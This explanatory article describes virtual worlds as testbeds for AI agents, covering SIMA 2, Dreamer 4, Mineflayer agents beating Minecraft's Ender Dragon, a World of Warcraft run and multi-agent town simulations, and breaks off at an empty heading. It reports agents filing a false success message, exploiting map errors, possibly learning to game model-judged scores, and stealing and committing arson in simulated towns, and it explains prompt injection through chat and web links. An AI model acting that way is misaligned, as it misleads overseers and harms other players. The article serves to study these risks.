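# Virtual worlds as platforms for AI agents, and the risks of linking them to real systems

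## What is a virtual world, and how can one be linked to the real world?

A virtual world is a simulated place that many people or programs share at the same time, each acting through a character. Online role-playing games are the best-known kind. Researchers and game companies now also put artificial intelligence (AI) systems into virtual worlds, to study how the systems plan, remember and deal with others, or to give players characters they can talk to. A virtual world can run on a single computer with no outside links, but most have several, such as links to players, the machines that run the game, user accounts and bank cards. These links mean that an event in the game can affect someone who has never played it.

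### What counts as a virtual world

The earliest virtual worlds consisted of text. Roy Trubshaw and Richard Bartle wrote MUD, short for "multi-user dungeon", in 1978. A player typed a command such as "go south" and read a description of the next room. *What Are Virtual Worlds?* (Bartle, 2003) gives a description that still applies. A computer simulates an environment, people directly control some but not all of the entities in it, several people can affect it at once, and it continues to exist and develop when nobody is there.

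Four features identify a virtual world. First, everyone in it must share the same space, so that two characters can be near each other or far apart. Bell (2008), in *Toward a Definition of “Virtual Worlds”*, excludes Facebook because a social network keeps its contents but has no geography. Second, users need characters, called avatars, that can act. A player's avatar can ride into a castle, for example, while a Facebook profile cannot do anything. Third, the software must apply rules, a sort of physics, without a person deciding each outcome. Fourth, the world should be persistent, which means that it keeps running and keeps its changes when a player leaves. In a test from Girvan (2018), *What is a virtual world?*, one user puts an object down and logs off. The next visitor finds it in the same spot, and if that visitor takes it away, the first user returns to find it gone. Bell excludes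 Mario Kart because it does not keep such changes.

Definitions of a virtual world differ on whether it needs human users. Bell defines one as a "network of people", and Girvan holds that a private server with a single user is only a simulated environment. Nevelsteen (2015), in *Virtual World, Defined from a Technological Perspective, and Applied to Video Games*, compared 26 technologies, from email chess to World of Warcraft. His definition requires that the world support software that acts by itself, but allows the number of humans to be zero, because a world does not stop being one when the last player logs off. This definition is more useful for AI experiments, which often involve no human players. The OECD's *Virtual Worlds* stresses a "shared sensation of being there together", which fairly describes what users like about these places but is a poor test of whether something is a virtual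 world. Nevelsteen leaves immersion and presence out of his definition because they depend on the user's perception.

Text MUDs have all four features, as do massively multiplayer games such as World of Warcraft. The operator of World of Warcraft runs many copies of its world, known as shards, and players cannot walk from one to another, so Nevelsteen counts each shard as a virtual world but not the collection as a whole. In his comparison, League of Legends, a team battle game, fails only the persistence criterion. Girvan would exclude massively multiplayer games altogether, arguing that a game imposes goals while a virtual world leaves its inhabitants to make their own. That distinction may help a teacher choose software, but it has little bearing on what an AI system could do there or whom it could affect.

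Minecraft, the block-building game, consists of many separate worlds. Mojang, the Microsoft-owned studio that makes it, lets anyone who buys the Java edition install the server software and host others under the *Minecraft End(er)-User License Agreement*. Each server therefore has its own operator, modifications and degree of persistence. A setting determines whether the simulation pauses when the server is empty. PaperMC, which makes one version of the server software, leaves this pause off by default, while the hosting company MelonCube lists a pause 60 seconds after the last player leaves. Buildings survive either way, but crops don't grow while the world is paused. Koster, a designer of such games, defined a MUD as "somewhat persistent", which also describes Minecraft.

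Roblox is a platform on which users build and publish their own games, and each player uses the same account and avatar in all of them. A popular game runs as many separate copies, which close when their players leave. Only the account, its purchases and whatever the game's maker chose to save persist. Nevelsteen did not classify Roblox, but he did classify Destiny, a shooting game that also consists of temporary copies around a central store of player data. He called this pseudo-persistence, meaning that the game mimics a lasting world without keeping one. Most Roblox games are probably pseudo-persistent too. Social VR is harder to define. In *What is the Best Definition of Social VR?*, Schultz (2018) had found no definition he was happy with after almost a year of blogging about the subject. He quotes an encyclopedia definition that describes people who meet as avatars in a simulated world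 through a virtual reality system. Bartle and Girvan both point out that a headset is only a way to access a world. Social VR platforms have the shared space and characters of a virtual world, but their persistence varies.

### Agents, and why they are in games

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts towards a goal. Nevelsteen's loose standard for software agents requires a program to run continuously without constant human guidance, but does not require it to learn. Many non-player characters (NPCs), which are game characters controlled by software, meet this standard. An NPC guard that attacks anyone who comes within ten paces responds only to what is happening at that moment.

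More capable agents go through a longer loop. Suppose an agent's goal is to build a shelter in Minecraft before dark. It first observes the world through its interface, which is the set of things it can perceive and do there. The interface might be the screen and keys a human would use, text, or direct calls to the game program. The agent might receive its position, the blocks nearby, the contents of its pack and the latest chat messages. It then decides on a next step, such as cutting down the oak to the left, and issues the commands for it. The game returns a result, perhaps that the axe broke. The agent records this and starts the next round from the new situation and the record.

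Stanford's *Generating Behaviors* (2025), a lecture on agents for virtual worlds, compares several ways to build the part of an agent that decides what to do. Hand-written rules are easy to control but laborious and brittle. Imitating recorded human play produces behaviour that looks human but copes badly with situations outside the recordings. Trial and error on a massive scale can reach superhuman skill, but it is expensive and the resulting behaviour is hard to steer. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text, takes little effort to set up and does surprisingly well at many tasks. Its training text covers axes and oak trees, so nobody needs to teach it that trees give wood. It accepts goals in ordinary words and can talk to other players. The lecture lists its weaknesses as a lack of grounding in the actual environment, a high running cost and unpredictable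 failures. A language model by itself also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program must save notes and include the relevant ones in each call.

Games attracted AI researchers because they supply a score, fixed rules and as many attempts as a computer can run. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, starts its history with a system that learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels and appeared in *Nature* in 2015. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed it by playing only against itself. In 2019 AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II, where players act simultaneously and see only part of the map. All of these games end with a winner, whereas a persistent world has no final score, goes on for years, and contains other inhabitants with plans of their own. An agent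 there must remember more than a model can process at once, plan over weeks or months, keep learning, and negotiate. Moufarek and Bolton may call such a world a "golden opportunity" because they are promoting a partnership with the studio behind the space game EVE Online, but the missing abilities they list do follow from how it differs from a board game.

The same article uses the word "sandbox" in two nearly opposite senses. The head of the EVE studio means a game in which players may do as they like, with lasting consequences. DeepMind's writers mean an environment cut off from other systems so that what happens inside it can't affect them, such as the offline copy of EVE Online on which their research programme begins. Only the second sense implies any safety, and an open-ended game on a public server is a sandbox only in the first.

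### Kinds of link, and the direction in which they run

A real-world link is any connection through which a virtual world receives information from, or causes effects in, systems outside it. A read link only brings information in, such as a weather feed that makes it rain in the game when it rains in London. A write link lets actions inside the virtual world change something outside it, such as a lever in the game that switches on a lamp in somebody's kitchen. Most of the connections that virtual worlds have can run both ways, depending on how the operator sets them up.

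| Link | Inward | Outward |
|---|---|---|
| The people who play | A player types news, names or requests into the chat | A character persuades a player to do something in daily life |
| The computers that run the game | The server loads settings and modifications from its disk | Code that starts in the game changes files on the machine |
| An agent's tools and internet access | A search result or a web page | An email, a completed form, a program that runs elsewhere |
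| Accounts and identity | The result of a log-in check | A message or a ban that affects the account holder elsewhere |
| Money | A payment that unlocks an item | A sale of game goods for cash |

Operators can turn off most of these connections or restrict them to one direction. Human players are the exception because they carry what they experience in the game into the real world. Any world with human players therefore has a write link that operators can close only by removing the players.

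Read links also carry risks. A language model receives both its instructions and its observations as text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. This makes prompt injection possible. Someone places text where an AI system will read it, worded so that the system treats it as an instruction. An outsider can then use a read link to steer the agent, and the agent's write links determine how much damage follows. Reading can also leak data, because an agent must send out an address to fetch a web page and can include the data in that address.

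### One Minecraft server, four ways

When a game, the agent playing it and the agent's language model all run on one computer with no network connection, engineers call the setup a sandbox. The agent can flood a village or burn down a forest in the game, but outside the game this only changes a folder of saved data on the operator's disk, which the operator can delete. Many agents, however, use a language model on another company's computers, so the agent sends every observation and receives every decision over the internet, even if the game itself is offline.

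Now the operator opens the server to strangers. This is easy because the list of permitted players is off by default, according to *Minecraft server.properties*, a guide from the hosting company GameServerKings, which also notes a change to that default in version 26.3. The server does check each newcomer against Minecraft's account database, as PaperMC documents. This check is a read link to an identity system, but it shows only that the account is valid, not who is using it. Mojang tells players that neither they nor the company can know for sure whether people are who they say they are. The agent's actions can now affect other people. It can wreck a house that a stranger spent three weekends building, or deceive a child who thinks it is another child. Strangers can also manipulate the agent. One of them might type that the owner wants the bridge gone, and the agent may believe it. As long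 as the agent can only perform game actions, the software limits the damage to a missing bridge.

Next the operator lets the agent browse the web so that it can look up a recipe. But a stranger in the chat can now ask it to find out where another player lives, and a web page written by someone who has never joined the server can influence what the agent does there. If the browser can submit forms as well as fetch pages, the agent can post messages, register accounts and order goods, so the stranger can act on the internet through somebody else's machine.

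The closest documented case concerns a different tool, Mindcraft, an open-source project that connects language models to Minecraft. It has an option, off by default, that lets the model write code and run it on the user's computer. The documentation tells users not to join public servers with this option on because the code, although sandboxed, remains "vulnerable to injection attacks". With the option off, the agent cannot turn a chat message into code on the operator's computer. With it on, the operator has to worry about the model's own mistakes, and if strangers are also present, a chat message from one of them can lead to a command running on that computer. Assessing each of a world's links separately will therefore understate what they permit together.

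Finally, the operator sells items. Mojang allows a server to be run as a business, provided it does not sell a competitive advantage. According to GameServerKings' *Minecraft Server Monetisation* (2026), once a payment clears, the web shop, which is outside the game, sends a command to the server, and the server grants the buyer a rank or a permission. Things in the game now have a price. If the agent destroys or gives away what a player bought, that player loses something she paid for, and if it talks a player into a purchase, real money changes hands. This can happen even though the software only lets money flow into the game, not out of it.

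A link from the game to the real world would need a way to turn game goods back into cash. Mojang's guidelines, which GameServerKings checked in August 2026, allow a server to have its own currency only if nobody can cash it out or move it to another server. Mojang separately bans blockchain technology, the basis of most digital tokens that people trade, from its game and server software. These rules are contractual, so an operator who ignores them can still build the outward link. GameServerKings could not establish how often Mojang enforces them against servers that sell things.

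## How do AI agents see and act in a game?

An agent on a Minecraft server can work from the picture on the screen, as a person does, or it can request a list of the blocks around it from the game program. The choice of interface changes which parts of the game are hard. An agent that works from the screen must recognise a tree before it can cut it down. An agent that uses program calls receives the tree's exact position, but it has to write code to walk there and swing the axe. Two agents can therefore show quite different abilities by finishing the same task.

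### Screen, keyboard and mouse

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the best-documented agent that plays from the screen. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model that accepts images as well as text. It receives a written instruction and a stream of video frames, and it keeps the recent frames and its own earlier replies. It uses these to write text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into presses of any of 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The agent then sees the result in new frames.

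An agent told to mine iron ore has to pick out the ore's texture among the grey stone, turn until the ore is in the middle of the picture, walk up to it and hold down the mouse button until the block breaks. Like a human player, it receives no hidden data from the game, such as the distance to the ore. But it has an advantage in control. The human players whom the SIMA Team recruited for comparison were sometimes slow to start, suffered from network delay, and struggled to use the controls as fluidly as the agent did.

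SIMA 2's main disadvantage is its short memory. It has to respond quickly, so it can process only a limited stretch of recent history. As a partial remedy, the SIMA Team paired it with Gemini Pro, a larger and slower model. Gemini Pro periodically looks at the recent video, gives SIMA 2 its next instruction and writes a summary to read the next time. Together the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

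In 2025 this kind of play required special training. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in ten game environments and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the SIMA Team had worked extensively on the models' instructions. The team therefore trained SIMA 2 mainly on recordings of people playing, with their key presses and written descriptions of what they were doing. It then had the agent practise tasks whose outcome a program could check. The training reduced some of the model's other abilities. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by 19.5% relative to the original model. The SIMA Team calls such losses modest, though this one is noticeable.

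More recent general-purpose models may need less preparation. In September 2026 an enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a puzzle game, in about 24 hours. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices. The model worked from screenshots but also received the player's position, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*. Much of Portal can be played without time pressure, so the run is not good evidence about fast games.

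### How human-like is SIMA 2's play?

Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the agent's performance as "significantly closer to that of a human player" than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives task completion rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. These rates support the claim, but they do not show that SIMA 2 plays as people do. They are averages from games in which SIMA 2 had trained, and the people also had experience of those games. The SIMA Team gave people the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and people did better without them.

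SIMA 2 was weakest at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a Viking survival game, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer bolts, the chase requires split-second decisions. People without a time limit did much better at tasks of this kind.

The SIMA Team also tested the agent on two games it had never played. In Minecraft it managed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People new to each game succeeded at roughly 19% of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA, another Viking game. These low figures come only from first attempts, because the team found that after two or three tasks people had learned the game's mechanics and were no longer beginners. The comparison fairly measures what a newcomer can do at once, but it leaves out learning, which people are especially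 good at.

The team cautions against reading much into direct comparisons with people, because people tended to fail by running out of time, while the agent tended to fail by exploring badly. SIMA 2 therefore comes close to people's success rate on short tasks, but that does not mean it plays as they do. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called it an interesting result in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He described real-time play from images alone as "hard mode" and noted that earlier attempts to train one system for several games had not succeeded. He was open-minded about the agent's potential for robotics, though he said the real world is both harder and easier than a video game.

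In its announcement, Google DeepMind listed long tasks, short memory, precise control and understanding complex scenes as unsolved problems. It gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers. The success rates come from the company that built the agent, and others have little opportunity to repeat the tests.

### Practising inside a learned simulation

Training in a real game is slow, and the agent may need millions of attempts. Developers can instead train a second AI model, called a world model, to predict what the game will show next, and let the agent practise inside those predictions. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned Minecraft this way.

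A world model learns from recordings of play that include both the images and the player's actions. One part learns to compress each image into a short code, and a larger part learns to predict the next code from the previous ones and the action taken. The agent can then practise without the game. For example, it chooses to swing a pickaxe, the world model produces the image that would probably follow, and the agent chooses again. Training strengthens the choices that lead towards the goal. The agent enters the real game only after this training, and there it again works from images, much as SIMA 2 does.

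Researchers have long used collecting diamonds in Minecraft as a test, because a player must first make a series of better and better tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first system to learn to collect diamonds from scratch without human recordings, but it had to practise in the game itself. Dreamer 4 was the first to learn this purely from recordings. It substantially outperformed an agent that OpenAI had trained from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data.

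An agent with a world model can practise a difficult jump thousands of times without running the game, which is useful if the game is expensive to run or if other people are in it. But this practice can teach the agent only what the world model has learned. If the recordings used to train the model contain no lava, its predictions about lava will be guesses, and the agent will practise on them as if they were correct. Dreamer 4's world model also takes in only 192 frames at a time, which is only seconds of play at ordinary frame rates, so it has no direct record of a cave that the agent left a minute earlier.

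Some world models can produce new places as well as imitate an existing game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 starts from a written description or a picture and generates a scene continuously as the user moves through it with a keyboard and mouse. These scenes are useful for testing agents because they are new, whereas a commercial game may appear in an agent's training data through videos and guides. When the SIMA Team placed SIMA 2 in such scenes, including realistic streets and landscapes, the agent could find its way to particular objects although it had trained only in games and research environments.

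The team then used the generated scenes for training. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes and improved on nearly all tasks there, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural scenes where it had not practised.

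These gains are hard to interpret because a generated scene contains no reliable record of whether a task succeeded. In an ordinary game, a program can check whether there is iron in the player's pack. In Genie 3, a model has to judge success from the video, and an agent trained on those scores may partly learn to score well without completing the task. The Genie 3 results also lack the kind of further check that the SIMA Team made in ASKA, a game where it had used the same method. Team members instructed the trained agent step by step through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. The agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it could before the extra training.

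Generated scenes may also change when they shouldn't. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article on the earlier Genie 2, reports that elements start to morph or disappear after about a minute. The SIMA 2 tasks in Genie 3 were mostly short walks to an object, which don't need a scene to stay stable for long. A test of whether an agent can run a farm for a month needs a persistent world.

### Playing by writing programs

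Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft, lets a program log in to a server as a player. The program can read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and take basic actions such as walking to a point, digging out a block or attacking. An add-on called a pathfinder works out a route around obstacles. Mineflayer does not contain a strategy, so a person or an AI model has to write a program that decides what to do.

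To get the iron ore, an agent might write a short program that walks to some coordinates and mines every piece of iron within 16 blocks. It runs the program, reads the text it returns, perhaps a list of what it collected or an error message, and then writes the next program. The agent never has to recognise iron by sight, because Mineflayer supplies the name and position of each block. This includes blocks behind solid rock, so the agent knows where to dig, while a human player has to search.

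The agent has no picture of the scene, and it reacts slowly. A person can stop digging when a monster appears, but an agent waiting for its program to finish can respond only if it wrote the response into the program beforehand. When the program ends, the game continues while the agent reads the result and thinks. The interface does make use of language models' skill at writing code, but somebody must restrict what that code can do, because it can reach beyond the game.

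### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

Minecraft has no compulsory goal, but players generally regard defeating the Ender Dragon as the end of the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents did this without human help. Each was a copy of the same general coding agent, which used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and played through Mineflayer. The researchers generated a random world, set the difficulty to Easy and disabled cheat commands. The agents could talk through the game's chat and keep notes in a shared memory.

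The agents' instructions contained a single paragraph about the game, which named the dragon as the objective and left them to divide the work. The agents also had general instructions to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons in memory and report honestly. Their shared notes were not spontaneous, since the researchers asked for them, but the researchers did not assign roles or explain how to play.

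The agents took on roles through the chat. Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed how to divide the work. Within a minute another, auratian, answered with a different plan, and a third, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!" From then on gyldenia looked for food and supplies, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the next area. The fourth agent, bulicame, went down to mine diamonds. The group did most of its work without discussion, exchanging only 229 messages before it won, about eight an hour.

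The agents opened the portal to the Nether, a dangerous second dimension, after 1 hour and 42 minutes. There they needed blaze powder and ender pearls to make the eyes that lead to the dragon. The pearls come from Endermen, tall creatures that attack anyone who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters with a ceiling two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and fought from inside. After five and a half hours they had 15 pearls.

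The blaze powder took longer, and none of it reached the ordinary world for more than six hours. At one point janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units, and a monster's fireball later destroyed a pile of dropped items. After that loss, auratian posted a rule for the others, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix.

Next, the agents had to find the underground stronghold that contains the portal to the dragon. An eye thrown into the air flies towards the stronghold. janesick threw an eye from two different places, recorded its direction each time, and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the agents' village and only 43 metres from the portal. On the way there, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Two agents told bulicame where the items were and when the game would delete them, and bulicame picked them up two and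 a half minutes before that time. The agents opened the last portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

The dragon fight then took nearly 14 hours, just over half of the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents used Mineflayer to read its internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, which a human player cannot see. They learned not to wait on the arrival platform and to approach only while the dragon was perched. When the dragon got stuck, they found they could reset it by leaving the area. All four jumped into the void within six minutes of one another, died, and returned to their beds.

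None of this could kill the dragon while ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian identified the problem and worked out how to reach the crystals without a pickaxe. An agent could stack dirt beneath itself to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down. The agents destroyed all ten within the next 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after they destroyed the last one, 27 hours and 14 minutes into the run, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

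The late discovery of the crystals is surprising, because their purpose is common knowledge among Minecraft players and the model had learned a great deal about the game in training. The agents did not always use this knowledge when they needed it, but they made up for that by persisting. They wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes on average. Dying did not stop them, because a Minecraft player who dies comes back and loses only what it was carrying.

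Writing code in advance also led to false reports. A program can post a message such as "I'm back with the powder" whether or not the trip succeeded, and janesick posted such a message one second after burning to death. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The server's log recorded the victory, so the evidence for it does not depend on the agents' reports.

### What the Minecraft run cost, and how the researchers controlled it

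Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost of this run from list prices. Up to the win, the four players used about $520 of computing at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The whole session, including a fifth agent that monitored the game and a further day of activity after the dragon's death, comes to $810 at the introductory price or $1,620 at the standard price. These estimates show what a customer would pay, which may differ from what it costs Google to run the model.

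Four agents running for 27 hours and 14 minutes make about 109 agent-hours, so the cost up to the win was about $4.77 per agent-hour at the introductory price and $9.55 at the standard one. Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for human players to finish the game. That is longer than the 27 hours the agents took, but less than half of their combined 109 agent-hours.

The researchers allowed each agent's game programs to control only that agent's character and blocked them from starting other software or writing files. The server recorded every program and message, and the researchers could pause or stop the run from a live dashboard, though they never needed to. The fifth agent, the Observer, looked for cheating and false claims and reported none. It used the same model as the players, so it may have missed the same problems they would. The researchers reviewed only a sample of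 the logs themselves.

These limits applied to the game programs, but the agents themselves ran on cloud machines with a command line and web search. Faldor and colleagues found no game program that contacted the internet, and no mention of a web source in the chat or in the Observer's report. This is reasonable evidence that the agents did not look up a solution, but it is indirect, because an agent could have searched from its own machine without mentioning it.

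The result has other limits, most of which Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. They describe only one run, their first, so it doesn't show how often the same setup would succeed. The run was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Mineflayer also supplied exact data, which removed much of the difficulty that SIMA 2 faces. Still, the run shows that general coding agents can pursue a goal for more than a day through hundreds of failures, in a game they know about and with an interface that suits them.

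### Other tools, other settings

AI systems from two community projects killed the dragon slightly before the Gemini team did. Faldor and colleagues cite both projects and claim only the first completion with the standard Mineflayer library and without a world chosen in advance or game tools written by people. In one project, a single agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won on Normal, a harder setting than Easy, using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. In the other, one model planned and another selected actions. They won on Peaceful, which removes most hostile monsters, in a world that speedrunners use for its favourable layout. The three results cannot be used to rank the models, because the difficulty, tools, map and number of agents all differed.

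In a World of Warcraft run also reported in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra used a fourth kind of interface. The developer of agent-wow, an open-source program for AI players, gave it the single task of creating an orc and completing every quest in the starting zone. According to the developer, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the agent finished in 40 minutes without dying or seeing any images of the game. It played on a private server, and agent-wow does not connect to the official ones.

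Agent-wow provides little more than a connection to the server, so the agent had to write its own code for movement and combat. It wrote a module to collect 28 types of message from the server, a script to turn them into a description of the surroundings, and another program to find its way using the server's navigation files. It also took the locations of quest givers and monsters from the server's database. The developer compares this to a person spending hours on a fan site, but Tom's Hardware points out that the server's own files are better because a fan site can be wrong.

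With this information the agent planned well. It learned new skills before entering the last cave, and it accepted both of the cave's quests so that it could complete them in one trip. It also benefited from errors in the map. 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, describes the agent walking through places that should have been walled off but that the navigation data marked as passable. The Gemini agents, by contrast, had instructions not to exploit flaws in their environment.

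The Russian article *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* (2026) concludes that the inside data and the map errors limit the run's value as a test of game playing. That seems right, and the run also covered only the first zone of a very large game. The run tests whether a model can build its own tools for an unfamiliar system, which is closer to software work than to ordinary play. The developer next wants to see whether one agent can reach the highest level alone, and eventually whether an entire server of agents can complete one of the game's hardest group challenges.

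## What happens when many AI agents share one world?

The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon divided the work among themselves, although the researchers had not assigned roles. Other researchers have put between ten and a thousand agents into one world, usually with a vaguer goal, to see how they organise themselves. In these experiments, agents have taken up trades, spread news, passed laws and kept ledgers of who had eaten. Some groups have burned down their own town or died out. The outcome depends on the language model, the instructions and the rules of the world, and only some of the experiments can separate their effects.

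### Remembering the neighbours

Agents can form a society only if they remember one another. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a simulated village of 25 characters, each with a job, a home and some relationships. A language model decided what each character did and said, and the researchers found a way to give each character the right memories at the right moment.

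The program writes everything a character notices, does or says into a dated list of short sentences, the memory stream. After a day or two this list is too long to include in every request to the model, so the program gives each entry three scores. Recency falls with each hour since the program last used the entry. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns to the event, so that making the bed scores low and the end of a relationship scores high. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. To calculate it, the program turns both into long lists of numbers and compares the lists. It then converts the three scores to a common scale from 0 to 1 and adds them:

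score = recency + importance + relevance

Suppose a character meets a neighbour whose father fell ill last week. In this made-up example, the character's memory of this morning's breakfast might score 0.9 for recency and 0.1 each for importance and relevance, a total of 1.1. The memory of the father's illness might score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, a total of 2.1. The program selects the memory of the illness, and the character asks how the father is.

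Two further steps, reflection and planning, make the characters more consistent. In reflection, the program asks the language model what general conclusions follow from recent entries once their combined importance passes a set threshold. The conclusions go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. In planning, the model outlines the character's day, divides the outline into hours and then into steps of a few minutes, and revises it when something unexpected happens. Without a plan, a character might eat lunch at noon and again at half past twelve, because lunch still seems sensible.

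To test whether news would spread between characters, Park and colleagues had one character plan to run for mayor and another plan a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed all 25 characters. Eight knew about the candidacy and about half knew about the party. The researchers checked the memory streams to make sure that the characters had heard the news in conversation and had not made it up. Five characters came to the party.

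Park and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered. They asked 100 people to rank characters' interview answers by believability, and versions without reflection, planning or stored observations did worse than the full version. This controlled test covered only the answers of individual characters. The researchers did not rerun the village with parts of the memory removed, so it is unknown how much the spread of news depended on them.

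### Project Sid

According to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Altera, now called Fundamental Research Labs, put a thousand agents into Minecraft, partly to learn whether such agents could one day work for people. *Project Sid* (2024) introduces measures modelled on the progress of human civilisation and reports that agents formed professional identities, obeyed collective rules, passed on culture and exerted religious influence.

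Thirty agents with the same general goal settled into different trades, such as farming and mining. The researchers had a language model label each agent's occupation from the goals the agent set itself. When they removed the components that let agents keep track of one another, this division of labour weakened. To study rules, they wrote a law requiring agents to put a fifth of their goods into a community chest. Some agents campaigned for or against the tax, the group could vote to amend the law, and the researchers counted what each agent paid. To study religion, they placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, in a population of 500 and counted how often its vocabulary appeared in other agents' conversations.

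These measurements are real, but they do not show that agents invented taxes and religion. The researchers wrote the first tax law, and the testers introduced the religion, according to Harper's report for Tom's Hardware. The agents paid taxes, campaigned, voted and preached. The researchers took these measurements in groups smaller than the thousand-agent world that attracted the headlines, so descriptions of life in that world rest on observation.

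BBC Science Focus reports that the project's leader, the neuroscientist Robert Yang, has said his team had to add mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing. The finished society's stability is therefore partly due to its designers.

### Five worlds for fifteen days

A Project Sid society ran for about four hours, which is too short to show whether agents behave differently after a week. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each, with ten agents per world. Each world was a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The towns kept New York's time and weather, and agents could read current news and search the web, so the worlds were not sealed sandboxes.

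The agents had more than 120 tools, which are actions an agent can ask the program to carry out, such as walking somewhere, sending a message or voting. Many tools worked only in one place. An agent had to be in the town hall to vote and in the library to do research. If it was anywhere else, the software blocked the action, whatever the agent claimed.

Each agent also had three memory systems: a dated record of events, a diary summarising its experiences, and a list of its relationships with the others. The agent had to search the record of events itself, whereas in Smallville the program selected memories by score.

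Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost compute credits, the town's currency, and each agent began with three. Every few days the agents could present their recent achievements and vote on who should get more credits. They could also give credits to one another or steal them. Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed with 70% support. Laws that passed took effect in the software and could add a tool, create an agent or remove one.

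Four of the worlds used a single language model for all ten agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth world mixed all four. Akkil and colleagues mostly chose cheaper models over the companies' best ones because ten agents running for two weeks make many requests. Roles, starting resources and tools were the same in all five worlds.

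| Model | Survivors | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | A moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None after about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals, most of them popular | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | None after 7 days | 2 | No votes | 0 |
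| Mixture | 3 of 10 | 352 or 237 | The most votes, only about 55% in favour | 15 |

The crime counts cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own article about the experiment. The article gives 352 crimes for the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues list that world's crimes agent by agent and reach 237, but do not explain the difference. The two accounts also differ on voting, since the company's article gives Claude the highest civic participation.

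In the Claude world, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Emergence AI interprets the 98% approval rate as a sign that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals. The voting rule may explain part of the high rate. The proposer automatically counted as one vote in favour, and a proposal passed as soon as six others supported it, so an opponent who arrived late could no longer vote against it. Agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, which fits this explanation.

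In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim hit back. About an hour later, a third agent threatened the victim and stole its credits. Such retaliation continued until every agent was dead. The Gemini agents wrote each other long philosophical messages and built shared stories with no basis in the state of their town, while the number of crimes rose almost steadily to the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they did not do what they needed to do to stay alive.

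The Grok society died out, but it was no more violent than the Gemini society. Both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, averaged over ten agents and the days each world lasted. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them. The Gemini agents kept themselves supplied with energy, while the Grok agents and the peaceful GPT-5-mini agents did not. Survival therefore had little to do with crime.

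### What the crime counts measure

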